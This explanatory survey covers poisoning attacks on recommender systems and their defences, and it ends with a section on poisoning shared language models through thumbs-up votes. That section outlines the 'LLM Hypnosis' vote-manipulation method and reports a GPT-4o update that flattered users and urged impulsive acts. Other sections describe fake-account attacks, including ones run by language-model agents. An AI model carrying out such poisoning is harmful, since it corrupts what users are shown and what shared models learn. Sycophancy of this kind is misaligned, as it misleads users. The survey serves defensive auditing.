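Lam and Riedl tested the first two kinds with 25 to 100 fake accounts. Their random accounts drew ratings from a bell curve with a mean of 3.6 stars and a standard deviation of 1.1. Each account rated every film in the system, because recommenders in practice give little weight to similarity based on only a few shared items. Mobasher, Burke and colleagues later studied attacks including the bandwagon profile in *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems*. The bandwagon profile takes less effort because a few bestsellers appear in many people's histories.

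Average profiles worked much better than random ones in Lam and Riedl's experiments, and item-to-item filtering resisted both better than user-based filtering did. Burke, Mobasher and colleagues explain in *Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation* that an attacker writes the whole row of a fake account and can easily make it resemble a customer's. But item-to-item filtering compares columns, and the attacker can only add a few cells to a column that genuine users have already filled. To link *Fishing* to *Atlas*, the fake accounts have to rate those two books alike and vary their ratings of other books. An operator who tests item-to-item filtering with average profiles alone may therefore overestimate its safety.

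### Choosing fake ratings by optimization

Fixed rules don't account for how the recommender learns. In matrix factorization, a fake account's filler determines its embedding, which determines whose predictions it can change. Suppose the next training step uses a fake purchase of *Fishing*, with the same error of 0.6 and step size of 0.5 as in the earlier example with Ben. If the filler has given the account the embedding (1, 0), the embedding of *Fishing* moves by (0.3, 0), and the prediction for Ana, whose embedding is (1.0, 0.2), rises by 0.3. If the account's embedding is (0, 1) instead, Ana's prediction rises by only 0.06.

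Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, turned the choice of fake ratings into a two-level optimization problem. In slightly simplified notation, the attacker looks for

F* = argmax over F in A of R( P( θ(F) ) )

where θ(F) = argmin over θ of [ L(G, θ) + L(F, θ) ]

The lower line is the recommender's training and the upper line is the attacker's choice.

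- G is the table of genuine ratings, and F is the set of fake rows.
- L is the usual training loss for matrix factorization.
- θ(F) is the set of embeddings that training produces from the genuine and fake rows together.
- P gives the resulting predictions for genuine users.
- R scores those predictions by the attacker's goal.
- A is the set of attacks within budget. With m genuine users, the attacker can add αm accounts, each of which rates at most B items within the permitted scale.

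If the attacker wants to promote items, R is the sum of genuine users' predicted ratings for those items, each multiplied by a weight that the attacker chooses. A negative weight suppresses an item. If the attacker wants to damage the whole system, R is the sum of the squared changes in predictions for items that people haven't rated. An attacker can also combine the two, for example by rewarding a high prediction for the target item and penalizing changes to all other predictions, so that the attack leaves few traces.

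Choosing F is difficult because every change to it requires retraining the model. The method starts with random fake ratings and trains the model. It then uses the mathematical conditions that a fully trained model satisfies to estimate how a small change to each fake rating would alter the embeddings. It adjusts the ratings in the direction that raises R, clips any that fall outside the scale, and repeats. A second version keeps the fake ratings close to normal behavior but is slightly less effective.

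On film ratings from 138,000 people, both versions changed the predictions more than random fake ratings did. Li and colleagues measured prediction error and average predicted ratings, so their results don't show how many people would have seen the target item. They also assumed that the attacker knows the data, the algorithm and its settings. Most outsiders wouldn't know this much, but the assumption is sensible for an audit because a system that withstands this attacker should also withstand a less informed one using the same method.

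### Neural recommenders

In *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Huang, Mu and colleagues (2021) maximized the target item's hit ratio, HR@K(t), using at most m fake accounts, each rating the target and up to n other items. The hit ratio stays constant until the target enters someone's list and then jumps, so an optimizer can't use it directly. They replaced it with a smooth loss that falls as the target moves up people's lists.

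The method creates fake accounts one at a time. It trains a copy of the recommender to favor the target, uses that copy to predict which items the new account would like, and adds the highest-scoring ones to the account as filler. It then makes those items less likely to be chosen again, so that the next account links the target to different items and people.

The experiment used neural matrix factorization, which adds a neural network to the usual dot product. The table shows HR@10 for unpopular items, in percent, averaged over ten items and 30 training runs. The poisoning ratio is the number of fake accounts divided by the number of genuine users.

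| Attack | Films, 0.5% | Films, 1% | Films, 5% | Music, 0.5% | Music, 1% | Music, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Random | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 1.18 |
| Bandwagon | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.94 |
| Li and colleagues | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 1.18 |
| Huang and colleagues | 0.07 | 0.19 | 2.06 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 1.61 |

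On the film data, the attack designed for this recommender did far better than the others at 5%. On the music data, random profiles achieved nearly three-quarters of that attack's hit ratio. Li and colleagues' attack lost most of its advantage against this recommender, presumably because they designed it for a different kind of model.

Huang and colleagues report that their attack made unpopular music reach more than fifty times as many listeners, but this multiple is misleading because the music reached so few listeners before the attack. In the music data, 35 fake accounts put the item in front of about 11 of 701 users. In the film data, 47 fake accounts reached about 19 of 943 users. Operators should report these counts next to the percentages, since an attacker who needs more than two accounts for each person reached may find advertising cheaper.

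The attacker did not need to know all the ratings. On a larger film dataset, with randomly chosen target items and a poisoning ratio of 5%, the hit ratio was 0.99% when the attacker knew all the ratings and 0.92% when the attacker knew 30% of them. Chen, Xu and colleagues also found that fake accounts designed to attack user-based filtering worked on neural recommenders. Among the user-based systems, those that measured similarity by Euclidean distance were the most robust.

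### IndirectAD's linking item

*IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack designed to need far fewer accounts. It promotes an item that the targeted users would readily accept and links it to the item the attacker wants recommended. In the bookshop, Ana is unlikely to see *Fishing*, because nobody with similar tastes owns it, but *Essays* is already second on her list. Fake accounts that own *Atlas*, *Baking*, *Essays* and *Fishing* would push *Essays* further up her list and lead the system to associate *Fishing* with it.

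The attack has four steps:

1. Obtain part of the platform's data, or data from a closely related source, and train a substitute recommender on it.
2. For each possible linking item, run one round of optimization to promote it to the targeted users. Choose the item for which the attacker's loss falls most.
3. Create fake accounts with random histories and add both the linking item and the target.
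4. Adjust the histories repeatedly to reduce α × (loss for the target) + (1 − α) × (loss for the linking item), retraining the substitute each time. In the main tests, α was 0.5.

Searching all 20,679 books for the best linking item took about three hours and 24 minutes. Limiting the search to the 500 most popular books cut this to about eight minutes and kept 95.5% of the attack's hit ratio.

Mao and colleagues always used WRMF, a form of matrix factorization for purchases and clicks, as the substitute model. They attacked WRMF and two neural recommenders, ItemAE and Mult-VAE, that learn to compress and reconstruct purchase data. The datasets were Amazon books, Amazon art supplies, games on the Steam platform, and MovieLens-1M. The target items were fairly popular, between the 75th and 95th percentiles of popularity. Each cell shows HR@20, in percent, among the targeted users without and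 with the attack.

| Data and poisoning ratio | Fake accounts | WRMF | ItemAE | Mult-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books, 0.1% | 10 | 0 → 1.14 | 0 → 0.76 | 0 → 0.76 |
| Books, 0.05% | 5 | 0 → 0.38 | 0 → 0.10 | 0 → 0.48 |
| Art supplies, 0.1% | 9 | 0.01 → 0.73 | 0.01 → 0.11 | 0.05 → 0.78 |
| Art supplies, 0.05% | 4 | 0.01 → 0.03 | 0.02 → 0.02 | 0.08 → 0.17 |
| Steam, 0.1% | 15 | 0 → 0.83 | 0 → 0.94 | 0 → 0.94 |
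| Steam, 0.05% | 7 | 0 → 0.83 | 0 → 0.24 | 0 → 0.12 |
| MovieLens-1M, 0.1% | 3 | 5.36 → 6.51 | 5.78 → 6.20 | 6.41 → 6.72 |
| MovieLens-1M, 0.05% | 1 | 5.82 → 6.20 | 5.57 → 5.99 | 7.04 → 7.25 |

The MovieLens rows are weak evidence. The clean system's hit ratio should be the same in both rows, but it differs by 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points. Three of the six gains from the attack are smaller than that difference for the same recommender.

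The best-known results, 1.14% and 0.38% on Amazon Books, are for a cluster of users with similar tastes. All the percentages in the two Books rows are multiples of 1/1,050, so these two probably represent 12 and 4 people out of 1,050. In the same table, the results for randomly chosen users are 0.40% and 0.01%. These lower figures make sense because one linking item can't appeal to everybody.

An earlier injection attack, which promotes the target directly, scored zero in both of those Books tests against WRMF. Mao and colleagues ran both attacks again on the same data and recommender, with randomly chosen targeted users, to study how easy the fake accounts were to detect. With ten accounts, the earlier attack reached 0.31% and IndirectAD reached 0.74%. With five, they reached 0.15% and 0.19%, a difference within the variation between runs. The linking item therefore seems to help, but how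 much is uncertain, and direct promotion can also work at these low ratios.

### From ten accounts to a million users

A poisoning ratio of 0.1% on a platform with a million genuine users means 1,000 fake accounts, and 0.05% means 500. The table applies the two Amazon Books hit ratios to all the users of such a platform, then to a single cluster of 100,000.

| Fake accounts | Hit ratio | Exposed, if all million respond like the cluster | Exposed, in a cluster of 100,000 |
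|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.14% | 11,429 | 1,143 |
| 500 | 0.38% | 3,810 | 381 |

The last column is closer to the experiment because the attacker tuned the fake accounts to one of ten clusters. It gives about one exposed person per fake account, as in the original test, where ten accounts reached 12 people and five reached 4. Some people outside the cluster may also have seen the book, but the hit ratio excludes them.

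These figures are only illustrative. Each percentage is based on so few people that one more hit in the experiment would add 952 people to the third column. Mao and colleagues also calculated the ratios unusually, dividing the number of fake accounts by the half of the users whose data they used to build the attack, then testing a model trained on everyone. Ten accounts are 0.05% of all 21,965 users, which would mean about 455 accounts on the larger platform instead of 1,000.

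It's also doubtful that effects scale with the number of users. The Books data has 172,066 purchases of 20,679 books, or about eight per book, so ten fake buyers would more than double the sales of an average title. In MovieLens-1M the average film has 233 ratings, so three fake ones hardly matter. Even a huge platform has many items with only eight buyers, and an attacker might need only a few accounts to change what the system learns about one of them. But that item would compete with a much larger catalog for the same 20 places, so the table could be wrong in either direction.

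### How many accounts does an attacker need?

Mao and colleagues describe an older view that an attacker must control at least 1% of a platform's accounts to have a noticeable effect. On a platform with a million users, that would take 10,000 accounts, which is hard to do when sites limit registrations from each device or address. In *Reverse Attack* (2021), Tzeng and co-authors argued that earlier attacks worked on stored data but were impractical on live social sites, and proposed an attack that needs neither the algorithm nor past data.

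The measurements show no sign of a threshold at 1%. In Huang and colleagues' results, the hit ratio rises gradually as the share of fake accounts grows from 0.5% to 5%. Whether the effect at 0.5% is noticeable depends on the definition, but on the film data it averaged less than one person.

Part of the apparent drop in the share of fake accounts needed comes from the size of the datasets. A ratio of 1% meant nine fake accounts in Huang and colleagues' film data, while 0.1% meant ten in the Books test, so the attackers had almost the same resources. The nine accounts reached about two people, even though the target films had fewer than six genuine ratings each, probably because there were enough well-rated films to fill everyone's top ten. Operators should therefore report the ratio along with the number of fake accounts, the number of genuine buyers of the target, and how densely the data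 covers the catalog.

What the low-ratio results do establish is that an operator can't dismiss an attack merely because it involves less than 1% of accounts. They don't establish that 500 accounts would succeed on a real platform. Mao and colleagues acknowledge several gaps:

- The attacker had data from the same source as the recommender. Data from an unrelated platform would probably make a worse substitute.
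- The fake accounts cost nothing to create, and their purchases cost nothing either.
- No system checked the timing of their activity, looked for bots or searched for networks of related accounts. The only detection tests examined purchase histories after the fact.
- The datasets were public benchmarks, much smaller than a large company's data.

A small group of fake accounts can also look suspicious. If ten new customers all buy the same two unrelated books, the pair may stand out. Mao and colleagues put the pair in fewer of the accounts to hide it, but this usually weakened the attack at the higher ratio.

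### Accounts run by language models

Language models could reduce some of the effort these attacks take. In *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) use one language-model agent to direct a group of others, each running a fake account. Some accounts rate ordinary items to build a plausible history, some promote the target item, and some stay inactive for a while. The directing agent judges progress from the recommendations the fake accounts receive. If the target stops rising or the system seems to be discarding ratings, the directing agent slows the attack or gives the accounts different roles.

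This attack, AGAS, had a higher hit ratio than every earlier method in the main tests, usually by a factor of more than two. It took about 24 minutes to prepare, while some older attacks needed hours of training. In a separate comparison where AGAS and two earlier agent-based attacks used the same language model, AGAS led by only 17–20%. The choice of model mattered more, as AGAS's hit ratio rose from 2.2% with Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, to 4.2% with Claude Opus 4.5. An operator who tests with a weak model may therefore underestimate the attack.

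The tests used stored ratings and retrained recommenders, as in the earlier studies. Language models make it easier to plan an attack and vary the accounts' behavior, but the attacker still has to register the accounts and, on many sites, make purchases.

Other recent attacks generate fake histories with different kinds of model. *Controllable and Stealthy Shilling Attacks via Dispersive Latent Diffusion* (Qiao, Chen and Yuan, 2025) uses a diffusion model, the type behind many image generators. *Shilling Recommender Systems by Generating Side-feature-aware Fake User Profiles* (Wang and Du, 2025) deals with recommenders that use information besides ratings, so a fake account needs to make that information convincing too.

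Attackers can also manipulate recommendations through text. *VirusCascade* (2026) attacks simulated recommenders in which language-model agents represent the users and items and keep written memories of them. The test measures how many genuine users see the target item and whether their other recommendations remain accurate. To tell whether the rating or the text caused the effect, the operator of a system that reads reviews should compare three versions of each fake account: one with the rating alone, one with an ordinary review, and one with a review written to promote the target.

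### Evidence from real platforms

Reports of fake reviews are common, but most don't show that anyone's recommendations changed. A seller who buys five-star reviews may gain customers simply because people see the ratings. A case counts as poisoning of a recommender only if there is evidence that the false data changed the recommendations genuine users saw.

In the clearest case, which Van Roy and Yan recount, people manipulated Amazon's collaborative filtering in 2002 so that it recommended a sex manual for gay men to customers who looked at a spiritual guide by a well-known Christian evangelist. The motive may not have been commercial. The case shows that outsiders could change live recommendations, at least for one pair of books and with the technology of the time.

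Other early incidents changed ratings or publicity, not recommendations. Lam and Riedl mention eBay members who bought good feedback to improve their reputations, which misled buyers who read the scores. They also mention that Sony Pictures admitted in 2001 to deceiving filmgoers with quotes from invented critics in its advertising.

Researchers have also attacked live sites. Mao and colleagues cite 2017 work by Yang, Gong and Cai, who tried to create false links between pairs of items on sites including YouTube, Amazon, eBay and Yelp by faking visits to both items. In a 2013 experiment, Xing, Meng and colleagues used forged web requests to add false activity to people's own histories on YouTube, Google and Amazon. Huang and colleagues report that all three services were vulnerable. Unlike poisoning through fake accounts, this attack alters the victim's own data, so it would work even if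 the service never pooled users' histories. It is also hard to carry out on a large scale, because the attacker has to reach each victim's browser.

A company that finds a group of fake accounts can collect better evidence than any of these cases provides. If it keeps the training data and the lists it showed to users, it can retrain without those accounts and count how many genuine users would have seen different recommendations.

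## Detecting fake accounts and limiting their influence

Most attacks on a recommender need several fake accounts, so an operator can start by making each one more expensive to create. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes three limits on attackers: their budget, their knowledge of the system, and their need to avoid detection. An operator can most directly affect the attacker's costs, for example by requiring a verified phone number or limiting registrations from one device.

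The IndirectAD attack needed about one account per person reached, so once an account costs more than showing someone an advertisement, a seller would do better to advertise. The shop can also train only on purchases, which makes attackers pay for their filler items but loses what the shop could have learned from browsing. Or it can wait a few weeks before using a new account's data in other people's recommendations, though it then learns about genuine new customers later. Someone who wants to ruin a competitor may pay much more than an advertiser would, so some fake accounts will still get in.

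### What detectors look for

The next step is to screen profiles before training. Each of the usual signals also occurs among genuine users.

| Signal | What gives fake accounts away | How attackers can avoid it | Genuine users who look similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating deviation | They rate the target far above its average | Rate filler items at their averages and the target slightly lower | People with unusual tastes |
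| Similarity between profiles | Accounts built from one template resemble one another | Generate varied histories | New customers who own the same two bestsellers |
| Timing | Many accounts rate one item within hours | Spread the activity over weeks | Fans on release day, or a class buying a set book |
| Co-occurrence | Many accounts combine two items that few others combine | Put the pair in fewer accounts | Early buyers of a niche item |

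One common measure of rating deviation takes the difference between each rating and the item's average, divides it by the number of ratings the item has, and averages the results across the account's ratings. If a fake account gives five stars to a book that averages two stars from four ratings, that rating contributes 3/4, or 0.75. A rating one star away from the average of a bestseller with 1,000 ratings contributes only 0.001. The measure therefore gives high scores to accounts that disagree with a small audience, whether they belong to attackers or to real users who liked an unpopular book.

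Supervised detectors learn to combine such signals by training on accounts already labeled as fake or genuine. Unsupervised detectors look for unusual patterns without labels. *RecAD* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2023) tested both kinds against five attacks. The ranges below cover all five.

| Detector | Kind | Fake accounts caught | Genuine users flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BayesDetector | Supervised | 90–91% | 5–6% |
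| CoDetector | Supervised | 84–86% | 12–14% |
| DegreeSAD | Supervised | 63% | 16% |
| PCASelectUser | Unsupervised | 0–6% | 1–2% |
| FAP | Unsupervised | 18–97% | 0–70% |

FAP caught only 18–34% of the fake accounts whose histories were generated by neural networks. It caught more of the accounts built by simple rules, but in the two tests on those accounts it also flagged 34% and 70% of genuine users. A detector that used only a few labeled examples caught no fake accounts.

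The supervised detectors look much better, but they need examples of the attack, and an operator facing a new attack has none. *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of GraphRfi, a detector trained on random fake profiles, against other kinds of fake profiles. On news data, the hit ratio for bandwagon profiles was higher with the detector (0.189%) than without it (0.169%).

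Attackers can also design profiles to evade detection. Qiao and colleagues used a diffusion model to generate varied, realistic fake histories, which were harder to detect on three datasets than those of earlier attacks. Representative detectors were also less effective against the accounts that Nguyen and colleagues ran with language-model agents. But evading detection can weaken an attack, as it often did when Mao and colleagues hid their suspicious pair of items. A detector can therefore be useful even against attackers who evade it.

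*SemanticShield* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) adds a signal that is harder to fake with numbers alone. A check of behavior that takes little compute picks out suspicious accounts, and a language model then examines whether the titles and descriptions of their items make sense together. The system performed well on six attacks and on others it had not encountered. An adaptive attack would be a harder test, because the attacker would know about the language model and choose filler items with a plausible common theme.

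### Genuine users flagged by mistake

In the RecAD tests, about 91% of the accounts that BayesDetector flagged were fake. The published rates imply that the test had only about 1.6 genuine users per fake account. On a platform with a million genuine users and 1,000 fake accounts, a much smaller share of the accounts it flagged would be fake. The first row below uses the detector's results against one of the neural attacks. The other rows show the effect of flagging fewer genuine users while still catching 91% of the fake accounts.

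| Rate of false positives | Genuine users flagged | Fake accounts caught | Share of flagged accounts that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4% | 54,000 | 910 | 1.7% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 910 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 910 | 48% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 910 | 90% |

In practice, a stricter threshold would also miss more of the fake accounts.

The RecAD tests don't show which genuine users the detectors flagged, but the signals the detectors use suggest who they would be. In the bookshop, the fake account that promotes *Fishing* owns both *Essays* and *Fishing*. Dev and Eva are the only genuine customers who own both, so a detector that relies on this pair would flag them too. Removing their data would delete every genuine purchase of *Fishing*. On a large platform, the genuine users at risk of being flagged are those with rare interests, new customers with short histories, groups who buy the same things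 at the same time, and very large accounts such as the public libraries on LibraryThing.

When a filter removes real users' data by mistake, recommendations get worse for them and for anyone with similar tastes. *Securing Recommender System via Cooperative Training* (2024) describes some loss of normal data as inevitable when a filter has to catch most of the fakes. Zhang and colleagues tested GraphRfi on Gowalla, a record of places people visited, and found that it lowered recall from 11.35% to 10.43% even without an attack. Recall here is the share of a person's held-out choices that appear in their top 20 recommendations.

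The operator can limit the harm by keeping a flagged account's data out of training while still serving that customer normally. Banning the account should require stronger evidence. A second check also helps. If it wrongly confirmed 1% of the 54,000 genuine users and correctly confirmed 90% of the 910 fakes, 540 genuine users and 819 fake accounts would remain flagged. This assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic, since a genuine customer with strange buying habits may fail both.

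### Training so that a few accounts matter less

Adversarial training tries to limit the effect of fake accounts that get through. A fake account changes recommendations by moving the embeddings, so this method moves them in harmful directions during training and adjusts the model to give good recommendations anyway. The operator doesn't need to know which accounts are fake. The model minimizes

L(θ) + λ L(θ + Δ\*), where Δ\* = argmax over ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ + Δ)

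Here θ is the set of embeddings, L is the usual training loss, and Δ\* is the most harmful shift of size ε or less. The weight λ sets how much the shifted version counts.

Suppose Ana's predicted preference is 0.7 for *Atlas*, which she owns, and 0.6 for *Fishing*, which she doesn't. Her embedding has a length of about 1, so moving each book's embedding by 0.1 in the worst direction changes these scores to 0.6 and 0.7, and *Fishing* ranks first. Training therefore widens the gap between the two books, so fake accounts have to move the embeddings further to reverse the order.

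An earlier method, APR, uses the same maximum shift for everyone. *Improving the Shortest Plank* (2024), from the same group as Zhang and colleagues, argues that this gives vulnerable users too little protection, since an attack may affect only a minority of users. Zhang and colleagues studied a simplified recommender with one item and proved that larger shifts reduce errors further, up to a limit that depends on the user's embedding. Their method, PamaCF, therefore sets the shift for each user to

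ρ × sigmoid((length of the user's embedding − average length) / average length)

where ρ is a constant and the sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A user with an embedding of average length gets a shift of 0.5ρ, and one with an embedding twice as long gets 0.73ρ.

They tested the defenses with an attack budget of 1% and five unpopular target items, which appeared in no user's top 50 before the attack. The table shows the results for matrix factorization on Gowalla. The first four numeric columns are top-50 hit ratios in percent, so lower is better.

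| Defense | Random | Bandwagon | Huang and colleagues' attack | A gradient-based attack | Recall without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.148 | 0.120 | 0.201 | 0.246 | 11.35% |
| GraphRfi | 0.159 | 0.154 | 0.174 | 0.206 | 10.43% |
| APR | 0.201 | 0.184 | 0.034 | 0.261 | 13.06% |
| PamaCF | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.021 | 0.079 | 13.48% |

On Gowalla, which has 29,858 users, PamaCF cut the number of people the gradient-based attack reached per item from about 73 to 24. Across all the datasets, it lowered hit ratios by an average of 45–50% compared with the best other defense. APR was less reliable, and three of the four attacks on Gowalla were more effective with APR than with no defense.

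Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy in image recognition, but here PamaCF raised it by 14% on average. One likely reason is that the shifts also keep the model from fitting noise. If so, a better-tuned ordinary model might close some of the gap. Accuracy fell gradually when λ was too high but stayed above that of ordinary matrix factorization. Each training step also takes more computation, because the system must find the harmful shift and compute a second loss.

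The attackers in these tests knew nothing about the model's internal workings and did not adapt to the defense. An operator should rerun the attack optimization against the defended model before relying on adversarial training.

### Guaranteeing part of each list

A certified defense limits the damage from any attack of a given size, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *PORE*, achieve this by training many recommenders on small random groups of users:

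1. Choose s users at random and train a recommender on their rows alone.
2. Have it recommend one item to each of those users.
3. Repeat this many times. The main tests used 100,000 recommenders.
4. For each user, count the recommendations as votes and show the ten items with the most.
5. Calculate r, the number of those ten items that must stay on the list however e fake accounts behave.

The defense works because most small groups contain few fake accounts or none. MovieLens-100k has 943 users, and the main tests on it used groups of 200. One fake account would be in about 21% of the groups, leaving 79% of the recommenders unaffected. With ten fake accounts, only about 9% of the groups would contain none.

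To calculate r, the proof assumes the worst, which is that the attacker controls every vote from a group with a fake account in it. Adding e fake accounts to n genuine users creates new possible groups. The number of new groups that include Ben, divided by the original number of all possible groups, is

σ = (s / (n + e)) × C(n + e, s) / C(n, s) − s / n

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s users from n. For one fake account in MovieLens-100k, σ is 0.057. Ben is in 0.212 of the original groups, so the attacker gets the equivalent of 27% of his original votes.

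The attacker has to divide these votes among several items. Fewer than r of the original ten items will stay on Ben's list only if 11 − r other items overtake the original item with the r-th most votes. The certified r is the largest number for which the attacker can't have enough votes to do this. If r is 7 for three fake accounts, at least seven of Ben's ten recommendations will stay whatever those accounts rate. Doing the same calculation with items that Ben is known to like, instead of the original list, gives a guaranteed minimum accuracy.

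Because the system can't train a model for every possible group, it estimates the vote shares from a sample. In the main tests, the settings keep the chance that at least one user gets a wrong certificate to 0.1% or less.

When there was no attack, the voting reduced accuracy only slightly or not at all. The table shows the share of the top ten items that were among a user's held-out ratings. BPR is a method that trains embeddings to rank items a person has chosen above other items.

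| Data and algorithm | One recommender | PORE |
|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100k, item-to-item | 33.1% | 33.3% |
| MovieLens-100k, BPR | 35.0% | 35.2% |
| MovieLens-1M, item-to-item | 27.0% | 26.3% |
| MovieLens-1M, BPR | 32.4% | 36.3% |

The guarantee covers only small attacks. In MovieLens-100k, with groups of 200, the formula can't guarantee even one of the ten items against 11 fake accounts, a number equal to 1.2% of genuine users. In MovieLens-1M, with groups of 500, it can't guarantee any against 28 accounts, or 0.5%. The accuracy figures above come from larger groups of 300 and 1,000, for which these limits fall to seven and 14 accounts. Smaller groups extend the guarantee but may eventually make recommendations less accurate. Huang and colleagues' 5% attack on a film dataset with 943 users involved 47 accounts, far more than the guarantee can cover.

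The certificate also doesn't rule out an attacker promoting a single item. If it guarantees nine of the ten places on everyone's list, an attacker might still put the same item in the tenth place on every list. Jia and colleagues leave finding a limit on this kind of attack to future work. Their calculation assumes the starting table has no fake accounts, so any already there count as genuine users.

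Training 100,000 recommenders takes a lot of computation, though they are small and can run in parallel. The researchers used only 1,000 recommenders for a dataset of ten million ratings. Using fewer hardly affected accuracy but weakened the guarantee.

### Removing accounts caught later

When an operator discovers fake accounts after training, deleting their rows doesn't undo what the model learned from them. The most reliable remedy is to retrain the model without those rows. In *ERASE* (Lubitzsch, de Rijke and Schelter, 2026), team leaders at European companies with millions of users report that their models reflect deletions only after weekly or monthly retraining, which can take up to a day.

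Until then, the operator can block the promoted item from everyone's lists. This also hides it from people who would want it, and a competitor could get someone's product blocked by promoting it with fake accounts that are easy to detect.

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular data faster than retraining from scratch. Exact unlearning produces each possible model with the same probability as retraining would. For item-to-item filtering, this can be as simple as subtracting the fake purchases from the stored counts. *LEGO* (2025) describes one approach for other models, which splits the data into parts, trains a model on each and combines their results. Deleting one user then requires retraining only one of these models, but a thousand fake accounts will probably be spread over all the parts, so every model would need retraining.

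Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing model instead of retraining it from scratch. *Learning to Fast Unrank in Collaborative Filtering Recommendation* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that updates only the users and items closely connected to the deleted data. They report that its recommendation quality is comparable to retraining and that it runs 50 times as fast as existing unlearning methods.

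Other approximate methods have a mixed record. One experiment in *ERASE* added spam equal to 1% of the training data, removed it in batches of 256 spam users, and compared recommendation quality with that of a retrained model. SCIF, which estimates the influence of the deleted data and corrects for it, was the most consistent method. On all four datasets, it came within 5% of retraining or did better. Some general-purpose methods lost more than 20%, and one lost almost all of its accuracy on a shopping dataset. *ERASE* concluded that most methods were too slow or too inaccurate to be ready for deployment.

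But good overall quality doesn't prove that the promotion has stopped. Lubitzsch, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Neighborhood-Aware Unlearning for Generative Recommendation*, measured the promoted item's exposure, which is the percentage of test histories for which it appeared in the top ten. They added fake accounts with bandwagon profiles, removed them by several methods, and compared the item's exposure with that in a retrained model. The table gives the exposure gap in percentage points and the recommendation quality relative to retraining for two Amazon datasets.

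| Method | Beauty: gap | Beauty: quality | Toys: gap | Toys: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0.902 | 95.4% | 0.221 | 97.8% |
| More training on the remaining data | 0.767 | 96.4% | 0.823 | 96.8% |
| SCIF | 1.309 | 94.7% | 1.232 | 95.8% |
| Training against the fake data | 0.072 | 2.2% | 0.073 | 0.3% |
| The same, plus training on the remaining data | 0.106 | 95.9% | 0.195 | 96.9% |
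| NAU, the paper's method | 0.081 | 96.2% | 0.074 | 96.8% |

SCIF, the most consistent method in *ERASE*, left the promoted items' exposure further from the retrained result than doing nothing did. NAU came much closer, but it may have suppressed the items instead of restoring their proper exposure, which would matter if they have genuine buyers. The retrained models still showed the items in 0.072% of cases on Beauty and 0.073% on Toys. If NAU had removed them from every list, the gaps between its results and the retrained results would equal these figures, and the measured gaps are very close to them.

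The recommender in these tests represents each item as a short sequence of codes, and similar items share codes. Making one item less likely can therefore affect similar items. In a test on the Beauty dataset, training against the fake data and then on the remaining data kept overall quality at 97% of a retrained model's, but quality for related items fell to 87%. NAU, which controls how much probability goes to these related items, brought their quality to 108%. In a separate test of removing unwanted items, NAU took 3.7 seconds, while retraining took nearly five hours.

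### Checking that the influence is gone

An operator can test an unlearning method by adding simulated fake accounts to old data, using the method to remove them, and comparing the result with full retraining from several random starts. The comparison should cover the promoted item, similar items, and any item the fake accounts used as a link or filler. The operator should also remove several batches in a row, because *ERASE* found that some methods deteriorate with repeated use.

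Comparing the models' weights can't show whether traces of the deleted data remain, because even two properly retrained models can differ greatly by chance. A successful membership inference attack shows that traces remain, but as Lubitzsch and colleagues point out, a failed one may only mean that the attack was weak.

Even perfect unlearning removes only the accounts the operator has found. If a detector catches 910 of 1,000 fake accounts, the other 90 stay in the training data. If the promoted item's exposure remains unusually high after a full retraining, the operator should look for more fake accounts among those that rated it.

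## Testing whether user feedback can change a shared language model

Many language-model assistants let people rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or choose the better of two answers. If the operator trains on these votes, the votes change the weights of a model that everybody uses. A poisoned record in a shared memory, by contrast, affects only the requests for which the assistant retrieves it.

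### How votes become training data

Operators commonly use one of these methods:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a reward model to score answers, then trains the assistant to write answers with high scores.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. It takes two answers to the same question and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other.
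- Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) works with single votes, making upvoted answers more probable and downvoted ones less so.

A reward model usually learns its scores from the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where r is the score and σ is the sigmoid function. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that A will win 73% of the votes.

User votes may make a shared model worse even without an attacker. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The updated model flattered users, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI believes that the votes and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept this behavior in check. Because so much changed at once, the case doesn't show how much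 the votes contributed.

Operators had several reasons to think that one hostile user could do little harm by rating outputs. Other users' votes should dilute that user's. Earlier research suggested that preference training mostly changes tone and style, not factual knowledge. And users can only rate what the model writes, so they can't add their own text to the training data.

### An attack that uses only prompts and votes

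*LLM Hypnosis* (2025) tested these assumptions with an attacker who has an ordinary user's access. The attacker picks the prompts and the votes, but the model writes every answer, so the attacker has to get the model to produce the false claim before voting for it.

The attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true answer and a false one, then upvotes the answer if it is false and downvotes it if it is true. In the stronger version, the prompt also contains the question the attacker expects other people to ask, so that training links the false answer to that question.

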